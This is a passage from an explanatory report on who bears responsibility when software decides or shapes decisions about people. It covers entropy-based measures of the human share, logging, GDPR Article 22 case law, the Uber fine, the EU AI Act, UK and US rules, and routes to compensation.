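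### Information as a measure of the human share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer measure how much a person adds to a long series of decisions made with a machine. They use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. In a simple case where the software only makes recommendations, the human share is:

H(Z | A) / H(Z)

- H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final decision before anyone sees the software's recommendation.
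- H(Z | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation, A, is known.

The human share is 0 if the recruiter always follows the software, because knowing the recommendation is then enough to know the decision. It is 1 if the recruiter's decisions are unrelated to the recommendations.

Suppose the software recommends rejecting half the applicants and interviewing the other half. Before anyone sees the recommendation, the uncertainty about the final decision is 1 bit, as with a fair coin toss. If the recruiter reverses one in ten recommendations of each kind, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain once the recommendation is known, so the human share is 47%. If the recruiter reverses only one in 500, the share is about 2%. An employer with a figure that low would find it hard to show that its recruiters make the decisions.

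The measure doesn't distinguish good judgement from bad. A recruiter who reversed one in ten recommendations by drawing lots would also have a share of 47%. One who carefully studied every CV and always agreed with the software would have a share of 0. In 2023 Douer and Meyer added measures for single past events, including one that depends on how reasonable the person's action was. Even so, a human share is little help in judging the responsibility of whoever chose the software or gave the recruiter 54 seconds for each decision.

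### Responsibility without fault

Contributions that are each harmless can cause harm together. The data supplier meant to sell records, and the model builder meant to predict which applicants managers would choose. Neither intended to put older people at a disadvantage. Luciano Floridi argued in 2016 that an ethics based on individual intentions will miss harms like this.

Floridi instead starts from the people affected. As Di Stasio and colleagues explain, he holds everyone who helped cause a bad result responsible by default, whether or not they were at fault. This resembles strict liability, and its main purpose is to give everyone in the network a reason to prevent future harm. It could justify asking the data supplier to help correct its records.

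As an account of blame, Floridi's proposal would be open to Thompson's objection to collective responsibility, that it treats careless and dishonest people alike. Floridi replies that the law already accepts strict liability and that the aim is prevention. That reply supports requiring people to help put things right, but not accusing them of wrongdoing.

Di Stasio and colleagues want to keep Floridi's idea while distinguishing the contributions. They define "functional responsibility" as having causally contributed to what a system does, and they apply it to people, programs and even datasets. They set out these criteria for a theory of it:

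- It must not assume that a contributor had intentions. Only people can be morally responsible as well.
- It must be possible to distribute responsibility among several contributors.
- It must be possible to calculate how much each one contributed.
- Every outcome must have at least one responsible contributor, and it must be possible to follow a chain of contributions from one step to the next.

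They also change the tracing condition to look at people's different functions instead of earlier moments. The drunk driver's responsibility goes back to an earlier time, but in a large system it can be hard to say which moment matters. If the recruiter doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility, an investigator should ask about those who built the model, those who should have verified it and those who decided how to use it. Using an opaque model is itself a choice someone made, even if its output can't be explained.

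This is a useful plan for an investigation, but the last criterion is weaker than it seems. It requires every outcome to have a responsible contributor, but that contributor could be a dataset. A theory could therefore meet the criterion even when no person had done anything wrong and the victim had nobody to blame. Di Stasio and colleagues accept that functional responsibility isn't moral responsibility. They also leave the formal method for calculating functional responsibility to later work.

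### Records that make tracing possible

An investigator can't calculate anyone's contribution without evidence of what happened. To find out whether the penalty on older qualifications was decisive, she would have to run the applicant's CV through the same ranker again with the penalty removed. If the vendor has replaced the ranker and kept no copy, she can't do that. The haulage firm and its vendor would need to keep at least these records:

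| Record | What to keep | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The model, parser and settings in use on each date, and who released them | Repeat the decision with the same software |
| Inputs | The original CV and the fields the parser produced | Find a missing job, or change one fact and see whether the score moves |
| Thresholds | The cut-off, who set it, when and why | Question the manager, and test other cut-offs |
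| Overrides | Every recommendation, whether the recruiter reversed it, and the reason | Calculate the human share, and check whether the reversals were right |
| Approvals | Who approved each rejection, what they saw, and how many they approved at once | Tell a careful review from one click on 800 names |

A taxi company would also need its cars' sensor data and its remote workers' advice. For an AI agent, the record of approvals should include the permissions someone gave it, since the dispute over the Kiro outage was largely about permissions.

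These logs show what people did, but not always what they were supposed to do. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers settle this while designing a system, using a table that links the software's functions and each person's role to possible gaps in responsibility, and each gap to a requirement that would close it. For the haulage firm, one row might record that the platform sends rejections, the recruiter checks a weekly sample, and nobody would notice if the checks stopped. The requirement could be that the platform holds all rejections when a week passes without a check.

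In a user study, experts rated documents produced with this method higher than those from an ordinary approach on six of seven quality measures. Most of the participants were students, and the researchers haven't tested the method on real industrial projects. The study assessed only the documents, so it doesn't show that the method prevents harm.

Records can become a substitute for control. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response, warns that logs and formal authorisations may show control only on paper. An operator who must confirm a prompt keeps formal responsibility but may have no practical chance to disagree. The haulage firm's log could likewise show a recruiter's approval every Friday even if the recruiter had opened no CVs. Recording which files the recruiter opened would expose this, if somebody read the log. Baum and colleagues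 point out that a million machine-readable justifications are useless if no human can read them, so the firm would also need short summaries, such as monthly pass rates by age.

It also matters who holds the records. In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs had to hire an expert to recover data from the car's computer. Hiring records can be harder to obtain because the vendor may have the model while the employer has the cut-off and the approvals. If each application carried a record of every tool that scored it, and applicants could obtain a copy, Workday and the people suing it would not have to argue about whether its AI scored their applications.

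## What does the law require, and who must pay?

Records help a rejected applicant or an injured cyclist only if the law lets them see the records and make a claim. Rules on automated decisions limit how organisations may use software to make decisions about people. Regulators enforce these rules mostly with orders and fines, and a company can pay a large fine without the people it harmed receiving anything. Separate liability rules determine who must compensate victims.

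### Article 22, step by step

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that this is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody affected objects.

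If the haulage firm is in Germany, the applicant first has to identify a decision, which is easy because the platform sent her a rejection.

She then has to show that the decision was solely automated. Guidelines from European regulators count a decision as solely automated if a person routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it. The firm could not rely on a recruiter who was supposed to check a weekly sample but stopped. Even if the recruiter had kept checking, they would have had no part in the rejections outside the sample.

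The effect on her must also be significant. The GDPR's introductory text gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example, so she would probably meet this requirement too.

The firm may still automate a decision if automation is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is doubtful in hiring because applicants may fear that refusing would lose them the job. Regulators accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. The haulage firm had only 900, which a recruiter could look at in 30 hours at two minutes each, so it would struggle to argue that automation was necessary.

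If the contract or consent exception applies, the firm must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or religion. Age and sex do not count as sensitive data, so the ranker's penalty on older qualifications would not trigger these stricter conditions.

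In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a person to step in on an automated decision, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. European police forces mostly fall under a separate directive, which has its own restriction on solely automated decisions.

### When a score is already a decision

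Article 22 seems to leave a gap when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a woman known in the case as OQ, a lender refused her a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

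If SCHUFA was right, it owed her no explanation, because it had decided nothing. The lender could not have given her one either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In December 2023 the CJEU closed this gap by holding that the score itself is an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU worried that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them.

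The court treated the decision on OQ's application as made when software calculated the score, with no person taking part. The ruling therefore does not depend on how carefully a bank employee looked at the application. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling as covering cases where bank staff were involved but almost always followed the score. That is a fair reading, but the court set no threshold for how often they must follow it. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the scores. If it refuses 60, a court would have to look at what else the bank considered.

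The same reasoning might apply to a hiring vendor if employers nearly always reject people its ranker scores low. But SCHUFA ran its own scoring business and was a "controller", the GDPR's term for an organisation that determines why and how it uses personal data. Many hiring vendors act as "processors", which handle data on an employer's behalf. In that case, the employer probably makes the decision and owes the explanation, and it would have to get the details from its vendor. Judge Lin used a different legal idea, agency, to address a similar gap in the Workday case.

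The CJEU left OQ's own case to the German court, which had to check whether German law contained a valid exception for this kind of scoring, as the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains.

### What an explanation must contain

People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian operator had turned a customer down because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her creditworthiness as too low.

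According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet had given the customer a result that did not appear to match the profile it had used. The company must also explain any such discrepancy, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*.

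A good explanation for the haulage firm's applicant would be "If your qualifications had been ten years more recent, you would have scored 74 and passed." That would show her the age penalty. But the firm could also truthfully say that three more years' experience would have raised her score to 70. Both statements describe a change in her data that would have changed the result, but only the first helps her bring a discrimination claim. She would do better to ask for every item of data that lowered her score than to accept one example chosen by the firm.

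A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law can't make a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access. SCHUFA's reply to OQ would no longer be enough by itself, because the regulator or court must judge whether the secrecy is justified.

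### The Uber fine

The largest penalty under Article 22 came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began when 171 French drivers, represented by a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

According to the Dutch data protection authority, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The EDPB's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, reports the authority's finding that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. The authority also said that Uber had since stopped the violations. In *Automated decisions*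 (2026), the French regulator CNIL refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" and points out that a blocked driver could not earn money through the platform.

Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers challenge suspensions. Suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare, were usually brief. Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

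The dispute over permanent deactivations is mainly factual, and Uber's records should help settle it. If they show that a person studied each driver's case before closing the account, Uber has a good answer to that part of the decision. Its argument about temporary suspensions is weaker, because a review after a driver complains does not put a person into the original decision, and by then the driver has already lost income. Such a review is one of the safeguards Article 22 requires when an exception applies. The figure of 126 covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, so it leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud.

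The authority calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about €44.5 billion. The fine was 1.85% of that turnover, and the maximum was 4%, or about €1.78 billion. The money would go to the Dutch state, not the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped drivers obtain their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action for compensation. The drivers may have to wait a long time, and the fine may be overturned. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

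On 11 November 2026 the EDPB, the board on which European data protection authorities coordinate their work, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027. Authorities that volunteer will examine candidate screening tools, and in particular the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the right of access. They could ask for records that applicants can't see, such as those showing how often recruiters overrule a tool's ranking.

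### Has Article 22 changed?

Article 22 is still in force as originally written. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would also make clear that a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The haulage firm could then reply to the applicant that automation was necessary even though a person could have done the 30 hours of reading.

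Member states seem to have resisted this part. An early draft of their common position dropped the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations on a final text can begin only after the European Parliament has settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In mid-November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned.

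### What the AI Act adds, and when

The GDPR mostly regulates organisations that decide about people. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also regulates those who build the software. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits, along with many police tools. The Act also bans some predictions of whether a person will commit a crime.

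Article 14 requires the provider (the Act's word for a developer) to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, and override it or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

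Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation of a decision that a deployer based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so the haulage firm would owe the applicant an explanation even if a recruiter had read her CV alongside the score before rejecting her.

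These duties address some of the problems with human reviewers. A recruiter with 54 seconds for each decision would not have the support that Article 26 requires, and one whose manager discouraged disagreement would lack authority in practice. But Green wanted deployers to have to prove that their reviewers reduce errors, and the Act doesn't require this. The arithmetic of reversals also still applies to a trained reviewer with full authority.

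Applicants also have to wait, because the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, have been postponed to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744, in force from 27 July 2026, made the change. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so people probably can't use it before December 2027 either.

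The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley. Cooley also explains that a vendor that lawfully puts a system on the market before the deadline can keep supplying it without meeting the new duties, as long as the vendor doesn't significantly change its design. A vendor with a poor ranker therefore has a reason to sell it early and leave the design alone. It isn't clear how much retraining would count as a significant change.

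Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date applied to such systems already on the market or in use before the main deadline. A welfare office could keep using an old risk model for years after private employers have to comply with the Act for new ones.

### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU but has replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there may generally make significant decisions by software alone if they apply safeguards, although decisions based on sensitive data remain restricted. Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, people must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The haulage firm would no longer have to show that automation was necessary, but the applicant would need a working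 way to have a person review the decision.

Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. Huq argues that an older rule could fill part of this gap for public authorities. Since a 1976 case about grammar schools in Tameside, English courts have required officials to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding. On this view, an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should check the facts of the case and also whether the system is suitable and reliable. This extension is sensible but modest, because courts intervene only if no reasonable authority would have been satisfied with the inquiries it made, and the duty does not bind a private employer like the haulage firm.

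In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and enough time to act on that view. The committee also recommended an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body, but neither these measures nor its standard for reviewers is law.

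California's privacy regulator has tried to define a real reviewer. Its regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision, so a recruiter who clicks once on 800 names doesn't qualify.

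As introduced in 2026, California's SB 947 would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relied mainly on the system's output, a person would have to investigate independently and find other evidence to support it. This goes further than asking someone to approve a recommendation, because the reviewer must find evidence the software did not supply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on the same subject, SB 7, in 2025.

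Colorado's 2024 AI law covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state postponed the law to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care but keeps duties to notify people, explain adverse decisions and offer human review. It covers systems that materially influence a decision as well as those that make one alone.

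### What a reviewer changes

Under several of these laws, an organisation's duties shrink once a person takes part in the decision.

| Rules | If software decides alone | If a person genuinely reviews each decision |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Banned unless an exception applies | Outside the ban, unless the score itself counts as the decision |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Allowed with safeguards | The safeguards don't apply |
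| California's privacy regulations | Notice, access and often a right to opt out | The rules on automated decisions don't apply |
| Colorado's 2027 law | Notice, explanation and human review | Still covered if the software materially influences the decision |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Oversight, notice and explanation | Still covered |

Legally, a nominal reviewer makes no difference, because the GDPR guidelines, the British law and the California regulations all require real involvement. But the organisation writes the description of its own process. A recruiter who spends ten seconds on each of the haulage firm's 900 applications needs two and a half hours, while a proper review at six minutes each would take 90 hours. After either review, the firm could tell an applicant that a member of staff had reviewed her application, and she couldn't tell which kind of review she had received.

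A regulator could detect recruiters who review a tool's recommendations in name only. The GDPR requires a controller to be able to show that it complies, so an authority can ask how long recruiters spent on each file and how many recommendations they reversed. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a compliance software company's advice to employers, recommends measuring both before a regulator asks. It also warns that a tool can determine outcomes just by hiding low-ranked candidates from a recruiter's default view. The weakness is therefore mainly in enforcement, because an authority that investigates a handful of employers each year will miss most nominal reviewers.

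A second problem, which better enforcement would not solve, is that rules on solely automated decisions do not cover software that influences a person's decision. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, HR and banking professionals followed the models' advice only loosely, yet a discriminatory model changed the pattern of their choices. They made the decisions themselves, by any reasonable definition, so these rules would not help the people they turned down. Laws based on the software's influence, such as the AI Act and Colorado's law, suit this evidence better. They cost more to comply with, because they also cover employers whose software played only a supporting part. But having to give notice and explain a decision is a fairly small burden compared with losing a job because of a fault that nobody can see.

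### Three routes to compensation

A victim who wants money usually has to use one of three kinds of liability.

Fault liability requires the claimant to prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused a kind of harm the law recognises. The vendor's head of product, who left the test results out of the manual, was plainly careless, but the vendor holds the documents a claimant needs to prove it. If a thoroughly tested taxi hits a cyclist and everyone involved took proper care, a fault claim fails.

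Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. The haulage firm would have to pay for its recruiter's negligence even if the managers had done nothing wrong. The rule doesn't apply directly to software, which is not an employee and can't be negligent, so courts usually treat what the software does as the company's own conduct, as the Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot.

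Strict liability requires no fault. In Germany, the keeper of a car must generally compensate anyone the car injures, however carefully the driver drove. The reason is that someone who benefits from a dangerous activity should bear its costs, and can insure against them. Strict liability also allows injured people to be compensated when nobody deserves blame.

The GDPR's compensation rule falls between fault and strict liability. Someone who suffers material or non-material damage because an organisation broke the regulation can claim compensation, unless the organisation proves that it was not in any way responsible. If several organisations are responsible for the same damage, the victim can recover the whole amount from any of them, and they can divide it among themselves afterwards. This helps solve the problem of many hands, since the applicant would not have to work out the vendor's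 and the employer's shares. But the CJEU has held that she must prove the breach harmed her, though the harm need not be serious.

### The new Product Liability Directive

EU law has made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. Directive 2024/2853 says that it does, including AI systems and updates. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier ones. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

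A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Two new rules make this easier to prove:

- If the claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Such an order could have spared the plaintiffs in the Benavides case from hiring their own expert.
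- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It can also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Under the second, a breach of the AI Act's safety requirements could help a claimant prove a defect, but only once those requirements apply.

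The directive also deals with part of Matthias's problem. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm, so the makers of Matthias's robot dog could not avoid liability by arguing that the dog had taught itself to gallop. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its own updates, or by its failure to provide an update needed for safety.

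The injured cyclist could still go without compensation under the directive, because a manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time made the defect impossible to discover. This defence is hard to establish because it depends on what anyone knew, not just what the company knew. A crash caused by an unusual reflection in a mirror might occasionally qualify, but EU countries may choose not to allow the defence.

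The bigger limitation is that the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't count by themselves. An applicant who developed clinical depression after hundreds of rejections could try to claim, but she would have to persuade a court that an unfair score is a safety defect and that it caused her illness. The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers and importers, so the haulage firm would owe nothing under it for merely using the ranker.

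### The directive that would have covered her

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused what the system produced. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would make easier.

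The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Under the proposal, the applicant would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault and that national law compensated her kind of loss, but she could have obtained the ranker's test results and used them. EU law now gives special help with evidence to people who are physically injured by software, while people who are unfairly rejected by it must rely on data protection and discrimination law.

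### What a lost chance is worth

Discrimination law is probably the applicant's best route. In most EU discrimination cases, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. Those facts are hard to get. In 2012 the CJEU held that a rejected applicant who seemed to meet the requirements for a job had no right under these laws to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information could count against the employer. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling gives applicants another way to obtain evidence, at least when software made the decision alone.

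Even with the evidence, her loss is hard to value. Suppose that without the age penalty she would have been one of 20 candidates with an equal chance of a job, and that not getting it cost her €30,000. She lost a 5% chance of the job, worth €1,500. Some legal systems, including France's, can compensate a lost chance. If the law instead requires her to show that she would probably have got the job, she receives nothing for her lost earnings, because 5% is well below half. German law allows separate compensation for the discrimination itself, but caps it at three months' pay if she would not have been hired even without the discrimination.

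A claim for €1,500 is rarely worth a lawyer's time. If the same ranker did this to 1,000 people applying to many different employers, their losses would total €1.5 million, and about 50 of them would have missed out on a job because of it, though nobody could say which 50. An individual claim needs facts about one person that may not exist, so a collective claim makes sense for this kind of harm, provided that the court can estimate the whole group's loss.

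Similar problems make other harms difficult to compensate. The man whom police searched in a forecast box lost 15 minutes and suffered some indignity, but he probably can't show that the forecast led to the search. A parent whose benefits stopped for six months may get the money back with interest, but she won't be compensated for the tenancy she gave up in the meantime unless she can prove that losing the benefits led her to give it up. The Dutch government has spent years trying to assess such losses individually.

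The second Robodebt settlement let victims choose between a fixed payment without proof of loss and a larger claim with evidence. A similar fixed payment for unlawful automated rejections would overpay applicants who never had a chance of the job and underpay the few who would have got it. But it would compensate people with real losses that are too small or uncertain to prove, and it would be expensive for a company that failed to look for a fault affecting thousands of applicants.
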